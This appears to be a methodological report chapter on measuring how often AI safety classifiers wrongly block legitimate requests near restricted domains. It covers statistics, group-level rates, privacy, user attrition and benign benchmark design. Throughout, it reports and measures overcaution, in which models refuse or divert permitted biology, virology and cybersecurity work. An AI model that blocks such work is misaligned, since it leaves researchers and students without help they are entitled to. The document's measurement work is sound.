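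According to the same article, a flag on Fable 5's developer interface produced a plain refusal unless the fallback was on. Counting only fallbacks would therefore miss blocked requests from developers who had left it off. Testers should count flags and separately record what happened after each.

### How to take a sound average

A tester should begin by comparing results with and without the classifiers on the same requests. The model responds once to every sampled request without the classifiers, and the tester stores the responses. The classifiers then run over the stored requests and responses. A request counts as an added refusal if the model answered it but the classifiers would have stopped it.

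If the model has to write new answers for the second condition, changes will occur in both directions. Write b for the number of requests that went from answered to refused, c for the number that went from refused to answered, and n for the sample size. The added refusal rate and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / n,

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Stored answers keep c at zero. With b = 19, c = 0 and n = 5,000, refusals rise by 0.38 points, with a standard error of 0.087 points. With b = 69 and c = 50, the rise is the same, but the standard error is 0.22 points and the confidence interval includes zero. The extra uncertainty comes entirely from the model answering the same request differently on different runs, which has nothing to do with the safeguard.

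The sample must be large enough to contain a useful number of flags. For a rate near p and a margin of error m, the required size is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

To compare two systems using separate samples, the tester needs enough requests to have a good chance, conventionally 80%, of detecting a true difference. The sample sizes below assume independent requests.

| Aim | Requests needed |
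|---|---|
| Estimate a rate of 0.38% to within 0.10 points | 14,500 |
| Estimate a rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 points | 192,000 |
| Tell 0.073% from 0.050% | 182,000 for each system |
| Tell 0.038% from 0.036% | 14.5 million for each system |

The 5,000 conversations of the 2025 test would be far too few for the newer system. At a flag rate of 0.05% per request, a sample of that size would contain two or three flags on average, and about one in twelve such samples would contain none. A tester who saw none could not conclude that the rate was zero, because when n requests produce no flags, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 3/n, or 0.06% for 5,000 requests. As a rough guide, 100 flags are enough to estimate a rate to within about 20% of its value, and 400 to within about 10%.

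These calculations treat each request as a fresh draw, but requests from one person resemble each other. A toxicologist who draws one flag will probably draw more. If each user contributes m requests and ρ measures how alike one user's requests are (0 for no more than strangers' requests, 1 for identical outcomes), the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose a tester samples a million queries, 50 from each of 20,000 users, and 0.05% are flagged. If the tester ignores the clustering, the margin of error is 0.004 percentage points. With ρ at 0.1, the variance is 5.9 times larger and the margin grows to 0.011 points, giving an interval of about 0.04% to 0.06%. The tester can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole users, with all their queries, a few thousand times and measuring how much the flag rate varies.

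Even a large sample can mislead if it comes from an unrepresentative period. Students ask more about viruses in term time than in August, and news of a software flaw brings a rush of security questions. The sample should cover several ordinary weeks and all the products in which the safeguard will run, including the developer interface. The tester should state which weeks and products it covered.

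The tester should publish counts at every level, along with the fields covered and the stage that produced the flags. In the million-query example, the entry might be 500 flagged queries out of 1,000,000, in 320 of 110,000 conversations, from 210 of 20,000 users. Readers can then calculate that 0.05% of queries, 0.29% of conversations and 1.05% of users were affected, and that affected users had between two and three flags each on average.

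## Measuring the rate among users who work near the restricted domain

Counts of flagged queries and affected users still don't show what those users were working on. To find out whether a low average hides heavy blocking of a few virologists, a tester can split the traffic into groups, such as biology research, programming and everything else. The overall flag rate r is then

r = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₘrₘ,

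where s₁ is the first group's share of all queries, r₁ is the share of that group's queries that the classifier flags, and so on for the other groups.

### How high one group's rate can be

None of the terms can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For a group with traffic share s and flag rate r_g, this means that s × r_g is at most r, or

r_g ≤ r / s.

A group reaches this limit if it receives every flag. The table applies the limit to the 0.05% average from the shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

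| Group's share of traffic | Highest flag rate the group could have |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% (one query in 2,000) | 100% |

A safeguard that blocks 0.05% of queries on average could be blocking every request from a group that sends one query in 2,000, but it can't be heavily blocking any large group.

Suppose a model receives a million queries in a day and the classifier flags 500, all of them legitimate. Biology researchers sent 5,000 of the queries, or 0.5% of the traffic, and received 400 of the flags. Their rate is 8%, close to the 10% it would be if they had received all 500 flags. Everyone else received 100 flags on 995,000 queries, a rate of about 0.01%.

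If each research query independently has an 8% chance of a flag, a researcher who sends 20 a day would meet at least one block on about 81% of days (1 − 0.92²⁰). Someone outside the group who sends just as many queries would meet one about every 500 days.

### When flags cluster

The 81% figure depends heavily on the assumption that flags are independent of one another. If the 5,000 queries came from 250 researchers who sent 20 each, the same 400 flags could be concentrated on a small group of researchers or spread across all 250.

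| How the flags fall | Researchers blocked at least once that day | Average blocks for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 81% | 2 |
| 50 researchers have a 35% rate, the other 200 a 1.25% rate | 38% | 4 |
| 20 researchers have every query blocked | 8% | 20 |

The group's rate is 8% in every row. Differences between researchers always reduce the number of people affected, because repeat flags on the same person don't add to the count. These differences also make the loss worse for the people who are affected. In the last row, 230 researchers would notice no problem, and the other 20 would find the model useless.

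Some users can get more flags than others because of how their software is set up, as well as because of their subject. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a report by Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, about fallbacks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The software company Hyrax (2026) concludes from the same report that the names of connected tools, or words in the standing instructions sent with every request, can trigger a flag whatever the user intends. If so, a disease modeller with a tool named after a pathogen could be flagged repeatedly while asking about spreadsheet formulas. The evidence is one user's report at second hand, but a tester can easily check it by sending the same harmless questions with and without the tool names.

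After a flag, later turns in the session may also go straight to a weaker fallback model, so the meaning of the 8% depends on what the tester counted. Suppose each researcher has two sessions of ten queries a day, and a flag sends that query and the rest of the session to the fallback model. If 8% is the chance of a fresh flag on each query that reaches the classifier, researchers still hit at least one block on 81% of days, but the fallback model answers about 35% of their queries. If 8% is instead the share of queries that the fallback model answers, the chance of a fresh flag is about 1.5% per query, and researchers hit at least one block on about 26% of days. Testers should therefore record fresh flags separately from answers diverted by an earlier flag.

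### Evidence that flags concentrate

Two classifiers with the same average refusal rate can flag scientists' benign requests at different rates. When Cunningham and colleagues set their linear probe and two external classifiers to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, the probe stopped attacks almost as well as the larger external classifier but flagged benign scientific requests more often. The paper gives no figure for the difference. A developer who compared only the systems' average refusal rates and resistance to attack would have missed this difference.

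An informal test on the website seconds0 measured how often safeguards blocked questions to Claude Fable 5 in different subjects, shortly after the model's launch in June 2026. The tester asked 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions that researchers often use to compare models. The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
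|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable's classifiers. The 36% block rate mostly reflects the tester's choice of subjects, since a test of only mathematics questions would have given 0% and one of only high-school biology 100%. The 95% interval for high-school biology, with 15 blocks out of 15, runs from about 80% to 100%, so 15 questions are enough to show that it was blocked far more often than mathematics. But chance alone could produce the four-question gap between high-school biology and virology.

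The zero for computer security conflicts with a result from the testing firm Vals AI, which found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The two testers probably used the same name for different material. An exam question about how encryption works is much further from an attack than a practical task on vulnerable software, so a rate for "cybersecurity" is hard to interpret without a description of the requests.

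### What Anthropic's product figures imply

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Second-hand reports also give the drop in total fallbacks, which varied greatly by product. Readers can use both figures to estimate what share of each product's fallbacks was due to biology before the update.

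Let b be biology's share of all fallbacks before the update. If biology fallbacks on a product fell by 85% and other fallbacks stayed level, total fallbacks fell by D = 0.85 × b, so b = D / 0.85. The last two columns depend on that assumption.

| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork, an assistant for office tasks | 55% | 65% | 22% |
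| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

The 85% fall in biology fallbacks may be an average that didn't hold on every product. But biology fallbacks can't fall by more than 100%, so if other fallbacks stayed level, biology's earlier share was at least as large as the fall in total fallbacks, which was 67% on Claude.ai and 7% on the developer platform. The large difference between products remains even if the 85% didn't hold on each one. That difference would make sense if people ask the chat service about their health and homework, while programmers mostly trigger the cyber classifiers.

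The developer platform's figure may also leave out customers who hadn't switched fallbacks on, a step that Anthropic's own applications don't require.

None of these shares is a flag rate among biology users. To get one, a tester needs the group's share of traffic as well:

r_g = f × r / s,

where f is the group's share of all flags. In the worked example, f is 80%, r is 0.05% and s is 0.5%, which gives 8%. If the researchers had sent 2% of the traffic instead, the same flags would mean a rate of 2%.

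Anthropic's statements imply a rough ceiling on s for biology as a whole. At launch, the safeguards blocked almost all biology queries but triggered in under 5% of sessions. If nearly every session with a biology question was flagged, such sessions can't have made up much more than 5% of the total. If 79% of the flagged sessions involved biology, as the estimate for fallbacks on Claude.ai suggests, the ceiling drops to about 4%. This is only approximate, because the launch figure came from early use and the 79% comes from a single product two months later. The ceiling also covers everyone who asked about biology, including people with questions about their own test results. Professional researchers must account for less, so the 0.5% in the example is plausible, but measuring their share would require a count.

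The same method gives a much weaker result for a later release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those were the only two categories, biology's share b of the earlier blocks satisfies

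0.40b + 0.60(1 − b) = 0.55,

which gives 25%. But if Anthropic rounded each figure to the nearest five points, any share from zero to about 50% would fit. The August estimate is sturdier because it doesn't depend on a small difference between two rounded numbers.

Even "biology" is too broad a category to show how the August update affected researchers. Anthropic expected the update to help mainly with everyday health questions, education and clinical work, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back. Suppose researchers in those fields had accounted for 100 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks, and the update removed 850 of the 1,000, all from other people. The researchers would still have 100 fallbacks, and their share of the total would have risen from 10% to 67%.

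### Defining the group

A tester should decide who belongs to the group without using the safeguard's own output. The queries that the first-stage probe passes on for a closer look are a poor substitute for biology research queries, even though the system already records them. On Sonnet 4.5, the full system refused about 0.9% of the queries the probe passed on, but that figure only measures how often the second stage also flags a query the first has flagged, not how often research queries are refused. A new probe would also change the group along with the rate.

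The tester would do better to start with information about the account, such as a stated occupation, an institution's subscription or answers to a short survey. Applications for approved access are less suitable because people whose requests have already been blocked are the most likely to apply. Without account information, the tester can classify users by their questions in one month and measure how often they are flagged in the next. The first month should be before the safeguard's launch if possible, since blocked users may have stopped asking about biology.

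The group can be a set of people or a set of queries, and the rate depends on which the tester chooses. The worked example assumed that all 20 of a researcher's daily queries concerned biology. If only five do and the rest are emails and code, the researcher meets a block on about 34% of days. The block rate would still be 8% for the biology queries but about 2% for all the researcher's queries, and the tester should publish both rates.

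An automated topic labeller can sort far more queries than people can read, but when the topic is rare, even a low error rate can mean that most of the labelled queries are wrong. Suppose the labeller recognises 90% of the 5,000 research queries and wrongly applies the label to 1% of the other 995,000. It then produces 4,500 correct labels and 9,950 wrong ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the flags, the measured rate among labelled queries is 2.5% instead of 8%. Experts therefore need to check a sample of the labels before anyone publishes a rate based on them.

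### Finding enough of the group's queries

A random sample contains very few members of a small group. At 0.5% of traffic, biology research accounts for about 25 of 5,000 random queries, and the classifier would flag about two of them. With two flags in 25, the 95% confidence interval for the flag rate runs from 2% to 25%. About one sample in eight would contain no flagged biology research queries.

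The tester can estimate the rate much more precisely from the same sample by also having experts label every flagged query. The developer already has a record of all 500, and experts can read them in a few days. Suppose they find that 400 came from biology research. The random sample is then needed only to estimate the total number of research queries. Finding 25 in 5,000 puts the group's share between 0.34% and 0.74%, or roughly 3,400 to 7,400 queries. Dividing 400 by those totals gives a rate between about 5% and 12%, a far narrower range than 2% to 25%. The experts should see flagged and unflagged queries mixed together without knowing which is which, because knowing that the classifier flagged a query might sway them towards calling it biology.

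Stratified sampling narrows the range further. The tester divides the traffic into parts, called strata, and samples more heavily from the one where the group is common. With the imperfect labeller above, one stratum is the 14,450 queries it marked as biology research and the other is the remaining 985,550. If experts read 3,000 queries from the first and 2,000 from the second, they will find about 934 research queries in the first stratum, compared with about 25 in a random sample of 5,000 from all traffic. The flag rate among those 934 would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points.

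This sample no longer resembles the traffic, so its raw average is useless. About 1.5% of the 5,000 sampled queries would carry a flag, thirty times the true overall rate. To correct for this, the tester gives each sampled query a weight equal to the number of queries it represents:

weight = queries in the stratum / queries sampled from it.

Each query from the first stratum represents about five queries, and each from the second represents about 493. The second stratum also holds the 500 research queries that the labeller missed, and the experts will probably find only about one of them. If that query was flagged, it would add 493 flags to the weighted total, almost as many as the classifier issued all day. Labelling every flag avoids this problem because the tester then knows the exact number of flags and uses the weights only to estimate the size of the group.

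### Reporting rates per person

A block rate calculated over all of a group's queries gives the most weight to the users who send the most. Suppose 99 researchers each send ten queries and have one blocked, while an automated process in another laboratory sends 9,010 routine queries and has none blocked. The rate over all queries is about 1%, but the average of the 100 users' own rates is 9.9%. The first figure measures the share of the group's traffic that the safeguard stops, while the second is closer to what a typical researcher would report.

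Neither shows how the flags are spread across users. In the middle row of the clustering table, 8% of queries were flagged, yet 156 of the 250 researchers had no block that day. The median researcher would call the safeguard harmless, while the 50 most exposed received about 350 of the 400 flags. A published result should therefore include the share of users with no block, the median rate and the rate among the worst-affected tenth or fifth of users.

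Some spread arises by chance. If all 250 researchers had exactly the same 8% risk, about one in five would still see no block in 20 queries, and about one in 14 would see four or more. With k queries per person and a shared risk p, the variance of the number of blocks should be about

k × p × (1 − p),

which is 1.5 here. Two subgroups with rates of 35% and 1.25% would produce a variance of about 8.4. A result that far above 1.5 means that some researchers really do face a much higher risk.

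If the tester uses the same data to identify the worst-affected users and to measure their rate, the rate will also be exaggerated, because some of them were flagged more than usual by chance. The tester should rank users by one week's flags and report their rate in the following week.

### Protecting privacy

This kind of measurement links people's occupations to their questions about pathogens or software flaws, which many would want to keep confidential. The privacy risk is greater when the group is small. If a table reports 40 flags among three toxicologists at one company, a colleague may be able to guess who received them.

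When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of traffic on that class of model, partly to help find and reduce false positives. It promised to log all human access to the data and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. A tester could work within such a limit by labelling queries within the 30 days, then keeping only each user's totals under a random identifier. This would allow comparisons over several months without keeping the queries themselves.

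Some customers' prompts may never reach the developer's archive. Help Net Security describes a system in private beta that lets Anthropic monitor prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure. If drug companies or security firms are more likely than others to choose this kind of system, a sample from the central archive will contain too few users who work near the restricted domain. To include those users, the customer could run the labeller on its own machines and return only the number of queries, flags and affected users.

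The tester can also combine groups below a minimum size, or add random noise to each published total. The noise must be large enough to conceal whether any one person took part. In differential privacy, the standard mathematical treatment of this problem, the amount of noise depends on how much one person can change the total. If the tester caps each researcher's contribution at 20 flags, a common level of protection adds a typical error of about 28. That is about 7% of a total of 400, but it would make a total of 15 meaningless. For very small groups, the tester may therefore need to study volunteers who agree to share their results.

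### Correcting for people who leave

People who are blocked often may switch to another company's model, and their departure makes the safeguard look better. In the earlier example, 50 researchers had a flag rate of 35% and 200 had a rate of 1.25%. If 40 of the 50 give up, the remaining 210 researchers send 4,200 queries and receive 120 flags. The group's rate falls from 8% to 2.9%, and the rate over all traffic falls from 0.05% to 0.022%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

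A tester can avoid this by fixing the list of users at the start and following everyone on it, including those who stop. One correction gives extra weight to people who stayed and whose early experiences were similar to those of people who left. Ten of the 50 heavily affected researchers remain, so each counts five times. Their 70 flags become 350, and adding the other group's 50 again gives 400 flags on 5,000 queries, or 8%.

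The correction works only if the ten who stayed resemble the 40 who left. The ten may have stayed because their blocks were less serious, in which case the corrected rate would still be too low. Some people also leave for other reasons, such as price, so the tester can estimate how much of the loss the safeguard caused by comparing the departure rate with that of similar researchers who met few blocks.

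Others keep their accounts but stop asking about biology. Their flag rate drops to zero, and a list of active users won't show the change. The tester should track the number of biology queries per researcher alongside the flag rate. A fall in both after launch suggests people have given up on the subject. A shadow deployment before launch gives the cleanest baseline, because nobody has yet learned what to avoid. If a model launches with the safeguard already active, the tester can use the same researchers' questions to an older model with looser protections as a rough substitute.

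Some of the missing users will have gained approved access through a verification programme. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one for the life sciences as well as the one for cybersecurity. If the 40 researchers had moved to such a programme, the rate among those left on the standard model would have fallen to the same 2.9%, but the 40 would have the help they wanted. The tester should count users who gained approved access separately from those who left without it, and include the blocks that the approved users met while waiting for approval.

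## Building benign prompt sets near the restricted domain

Traffic counts require a developer's logs, and they miss people who have already stopped asking. A tester without logs can write a near-domain benign set, a collection of legitimate requests that resemble restricted ones in topic, wording or method, then send it to the guarded model and count the blocks. Outsiders can do this, developers can do it before launch, and either can test two versions of a safeguard on the same prompts. But the tester decides how hard the prompts are to distinguish from restricted requests, and that decision can change the result more than replacing the classifier would.

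### Why general over-refusal sets fall short

Researchers built the early sets to test whether models refuse harmless questions that sound alarming. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten types, such as figures of speech, video-game violence and historical events. It also includes 200 unsafe questions for contrast, made by changing a few words in the safe ones, such as "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) to "kill a person".

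XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B handled nearly all of XSTest's questions properly. They automated the writing of prompts to get a larger and harder set. A model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each as five prompts that should be harmless but still look dangerous. Three other models voted on whether each prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed.

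Neither set can reveal much about a safeguard against biological weapons, because their categories include violence, privacy and hate, which such a safeguard doesn't target. It could block every virology question and still score close to zero for over-refusal on a set that contains hardly any virology. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes over-refusal sets for usually covering discrimination, violence and fraud but neglecting dual-use fields.

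Later general sets are harder but just as broad. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) describes PHTest, which generates harmless prompts tailored to a particular model, and FalseReject, which has 16,000 queries in 44 categories. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) repeatedly alters prompts to provoke more refusals and keeps 582 that passed its safety filter. As recently as June 2026, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) used the hard part of OR-Bench alongside PHTest, FalseReject and two other general sets.

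The more useful successors for a domain-scoped safeguard cover a single field, as BioTIER and RefusalBench do for biology. For cybersecurity, *PurpCode* (2025) uses 750 benign requests from the CyberSecEval benchmark, all for code that someone could mistake for an attack, and adds 589 shorter requests of its own.

### Sources of near-domain prompts

The easiest prompts use a dangerous word in an innocent sense, as in "How do I make my video go viral?" *Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates them from a grid that pairs alarming words with harmless contexts, such as "shoot" in competitive games or "morphine" in academic chemistry. A tester can compare rows and columns to see whether the flags depend on the word or the context. A well-trained classifier should rarely flag these prompts, so they are mainly a simple check for reliance on keywords.

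Textbook and examination questions, such as "Why don't antibiotics work against viruses?", are closer to the restricted field. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on chemistry questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The answers are already in print, so a flag on one of these questions is very likely a mistake. BioTIER, by Marshall and colleagues, includes prompts that are closer still. Ten of the 24 themes in its benign part are requests for general or widely known facts about risky subjects, including virology and bioweapons.

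Questions from routine clinical and laboratory work add practical detail. A pharmacist might ask, "Our fridge failed overnight. Which of these vaccines can we still use?" The answer contains temperatures, times and steps, so it resembles a protocol in form and includes more text that could trigger an output classifier. Such questions fill a gap in BioTIER, whose benign prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the ones models are meant to refuse. A classifier that flagged any long, practical biology question could do well on BioTIER and still be useless in a hospital laboratory.

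Requests collected from practitioners show haste, use jargon and leave out context, which invented prompts usually don't. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,390 single-turn conversations from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. A harmless request of this kind would be "Which of these log entries shows how the intruder got in?"

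Testers should leave such requests as written. When Campbell and colleagues removed statements like "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, because they describe rewording prompts that models had already refused, and a model might have answered the original wording on a second attempt. The competition also covers only one kind of work, and students under live attack probably ask for different help than a bank's security staff do on an ordinary day.

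### Benign twins

An author writes a benign twin by changing only what makes a harmful prompt harmful. FORTRESS, from the data company Scale AI, has 500 public pairs of this kind. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a modern retelling of the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston in which the thieves get past current security systems, and the benign twin asks for a recollection of the event.

The two prompts share a topic but differ in form. The harmful one is more than twice as long and sets up an elaborate scenario, while its benign twin is a plain history question. A classifier that reacted only to elaborate scenarios would classify both correctly without detecting the danger.

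FORTRESS also has few prompts in the fields that most domain-scoped safeguards cover. Only 30 of its 500 public pairs concern biology and 37 concern chemistry, and it leaves out offensive cyber operations. A safeguard that flagged all 30 benign biology twins and nothing else would flag only 6% of the benign prompts in the whole set. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the design to 1,235 tasks across English and Korean, each with a benign twin that uses similar keywords. Twins in several languages help because a classifier may flag a harmless question in one language and pass it in another.

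Weidener and colleagues matched form more strictly in RefusalBench. Each of its 47 triples sets the same protein-design task for a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. They checked that no technical keyword appeared at only one risk level, and they found no significant difference in prompt length between levels. But a length test of this kind is weak with 47 prompts per level, because the share of prompts below a given length could differ by more than 25 percentage points between two levels without reaching significance. Small differences in wording also remain. In the triple printed in the paper, the dual-use prompt asks for tighter binding than the benign one.

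RefusalBench keeps the task the same and changes the target, while *Safety for Whom?* uses pairs that keep the event or institution and change the request from explaining to persuading. Keeping the topic the same is the harder test for a domain-scoped classifier, because one that has learned only to recognise the topic will flag both prompts in a pair.

### Long agentic tasks

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, reading files and running software. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to merge three inventory spreadsheets, and one row lists a toxin bought for an antivenom study. The job is clerical, but the toxin's name stays in the conversation once the agent reads that row. If each of 40 steps has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about a third of runs will be flagged at least once.

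*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 61 routine tasks from published research and cites, for each, a paper in which the task would have been relevant. One asks the agent to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom developers do. These tasks involve substantial work in the field, and Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that an ideal agent would accept all of them. A refusal here therefore counts as a cost on the broad account but not necessarily on the narrow one.

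Agentic tests also need a clear rule for runs that fail for reasons other than a block. Wintermute and colleagues counted runs with no usable output, about a tenth of their 5,136 runs, as not blocked. This keeps crashes from inflating the refusal rate, but it would hide any block that looked like a crash. Reporting failed runs separately avoids the problem.

### Setting and reporting difficulty

A prompt's source is only a rough guide to its difficulty. An exam question about a nerve toxin may look more dangerous than a defender's question about log files, so a tester should base each prompt's difficulty level on something else.

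One way to measure a benign prompt's distance from the restricted domain is to count the conditions in the written rule that it doesn't meet. For example, an invented rule might forbid practical instructions for making a listed pathogen spread more easily. A request breaks this rule if it concerns a listed pathogen, aims to increase spread and asks for instructions. A question about baking with yeast that asks for no instructions meets none of these conditions, so its distance is three. "Which listed pathogens infect cattle?" has a distance of two, and "How should we disinfect a ward after a case of a listed disease?" has a distance of one. Anyone with the rules can repeat the count, but it treats all conditions as equally important, and developers don't always publish their rules in full.

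Experts can also rate prompts directly. Linder and colleagues propose five dimensions for cyber requests: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users would send it. As with labelling, the experts should finish rating before they see any flags.

Similarity to restricted prompts can be calculated. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If x is the vector of a benign prompt and R is a collection of vectors for restricted ones, the similarity is

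sim(x) = the largest value of (x · r) / (|x| |r|) over all r in R.

A value near 1 means that some restricted prompt is very close in meaning to the benign one. Campbell and colleagues offer indirect support for measuring difficulty by meaning rather than by counting alarming words. They trained one predictor of refusals on embeddings and another on the presence of security jargon and claims of authorisation. Given one refused and one answered prompt, the embedding predictor ranked the refused one higher 83% of the time, and the other predictor did so 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But the embedding predictor learned from the refusals themselves, so this doesn't prove that closeness to harmful prompts caused the refusals. Measuring closeness to restricted prompts also requires the tester to store a collection of them securely.

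### The circularity of a reference classifier

The quickest way to find difficult prompts is to run a classifier over a large pool and keep the ones it flags. Cui and colleagues similarly built the hard subset of OR-Bench from about 1,000 supposedly safe prompts that several leading models had refused.

This makes the result depend on the classifier used to choose the prompts. Suppose classifiers A and B each flag 100 of the same 1,000 benign prompts, and 40 of those prompts are flagged by both. Each has a flag rate of 10%. If a tester builds a hard set from the 100 prompts that A flagged, A flags 100% of it and B flags 40%, although the two are equally accurate on the full 1,000. Cui and colleagues may have seen this effect. The largest Llama 2 model refused slightly less than the smaller ones on their full prompt set but more on the hard subset, and they suggest that how they selected the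 hard prompts may be the reason.

Selecting prompts that a classifier refuses also collects harmful prompts that were mislabelled as benign. In a comparison with expert labels, OR-Bench's three-model vote wrongly approved 16% of harmful prompts, and Cui and colleagues calculate that up to 1.8% of the prompts it approved could be harmful. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts labelled benign contains 200 (2%) that are harmful. If the reference classifier flags 90% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the benign ones, the tester collects 180 harmful prompts and 490 benign ones. More than a quarter of the hard benign set is then harmful, and a classifier that correctly blocks those prompts will appear to be blocking legitimate requests.

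The tester can limit both problems by having experts choose the prompts and using reference classifiers only to sort the approved prompts into levels. Several classifiers from different developers are better than one, and none should be under test. Knight and colleagues took a similar precaution with the harmful half of FORTRESS, developing about a fifth of the prompts against models from each of four large developers and the rest against other developers' models.

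### How the mix changes the rate

Suppose a classifier flags 0.25% of benign prompts at level 1 (the easiest), 2% at level 2, 10% at level 3 and 50% at level 4. Three testers each write 1,000 benign prompts.

| Set | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Expected flags | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 1% |
| Even | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 156 | 15.6% |
| Hard | 0 | 250 | 200 | 550 | 300 | 30% |

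All three rates are correct for the same classifier at the same threshold, so a developer could quote the 1% and a critic the 30% without either misreporting a result.

XSTest shows how much refusal rates can differ between types of safe prompt. An early Llama 2 model fully refused 12% of the questions that used figures of speech and 96% of those that put violent words in a safe context, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. Its overall rate of 38% depends on the test having 25 questions of each type. With more figures of speech and fewer safe-context questions, the same model would have had a much lower rate.

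A published result should give the number of prompts and flags at every level, along with the method used to assign the levels. Readers can then recalculate the overall flag rate for any mix of levels. They should compare overall rates only between classifiers tested on the same prompts.

### How many prompts to write

The 3/n limit on a sample with no flags matters more for a test set, which is usually far smaller than a sample of traffic. It comes from the chance of seeing no flags, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true flag rate is p and the n prompts are independent. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

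(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, zero flags in 300 prompts still allows a true rate of about 1%, and zero in the 30 biology twins of FORTRESS would allow nearly 10%. The rule applies to each level separately. If a tester divides 300 prompts evenly among four levels, zero flags at one level rules out only rates above about 4%.

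A tester should count independent prompt ideas rather than runs or rewordings, because running the same prompt again may add no new information. In a separate test of prompts that any careful model should refuse, Weidener and colleagues report that several models refused 75 out of 75 attempts, with a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100%. But the 75 attempts were five runs of each of 15 prompts. If a model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, there are only 15 independent results, and the interval starts at about 80%. Close paraphrases in a benign set cause the same problem.

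Where flags do occur, 100 prompts per level give only a rough estimate. Fifteen flags in 100 are compatible with a true rate from 9% to 23%. About 385 prompts would keep the margin of error within five points whatever the rate.

The effort needed to reach that number depends on how much expertise the review requires. Six graduate students chose the 589 cyber prompts in *PurpCode* from over 3,000 candidates in 24 person-hours, or less than half a minute per candidate. That may be enough time to pick out plainly harmless coding requests, but it would not be enough for biology prompts near the boundary, where a tester should plan for repeated specialist review like BioTIER's.

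### Expert review and control prompts

Reviewers should confirm that the rules allow each prompt and that a legitimate user would plausibly send it. Automated rewriting can produce implausible prompts as well as unsafe ones. In early trials for OR-Bench, the rewriting model produced requests to explain how to make a bomb while complying with legal regulations, until Cui and colleagues instructed it to avoid that style. Reviewers can also look for gaps in coverage. Marshall and colleagues analysed their approved prompts by theme, type of organism and style, then had specialists write more for categories that had too few.

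A benign set also needs some prompts that the safeguard should block. Without them, a classifier that never flags anything gets a perfect score, and a tester who has accidentally connected to an unguarded model won't notice. Weidener and colleagues used 15 such prompts and found that three of their 19 models refused almost none of them. By contrast, RefusalBench includes routine biology programming tasks that a well-calibrated model should hardly ever refuse. Frequent flags on these tasks would suggest that the safeguard reacts to biology in general.

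### Private prompts and training on the test

Once a set is public, developers can train on it, either deliberately or because it turns up in data they collect. Training on benign prompts near the boundary is good practice. In *Safety for Whom?*, adding matched pairs to the training data sharply reduced false refusals on similar prompts. But when developers train and test on the same prompts, the score improves more than users' experience does.

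Tuning a threshold on a prompt set has a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues tuned theirs partly on OR-Bench, so a good result on OR-Bench shows only that they met the limit they had set.

To detect whether a developer has trained on the published prompts, the tester can keep a random part of the set private, with each prompt and its twin on the same side of the split. Suppose a classifier flags 15% of 300 public prompts and 15% of 300 private ones. After an update, it flags 5% of the public prompts but still 15% of the private ones. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance, and the developer has probably trained on the public prompts. Knight et al. and Marshall et al. both hold prompts back. Scale AI lists more than 1,010 adversarial prompts in the full FORTRESS set, about twice the public number.

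Private prompts don't stay fully private once a tester sends them to a developer that stores its traffic. The tester can ask the developer to exclude test traffic from training, or can replace some of the prompts after each round.

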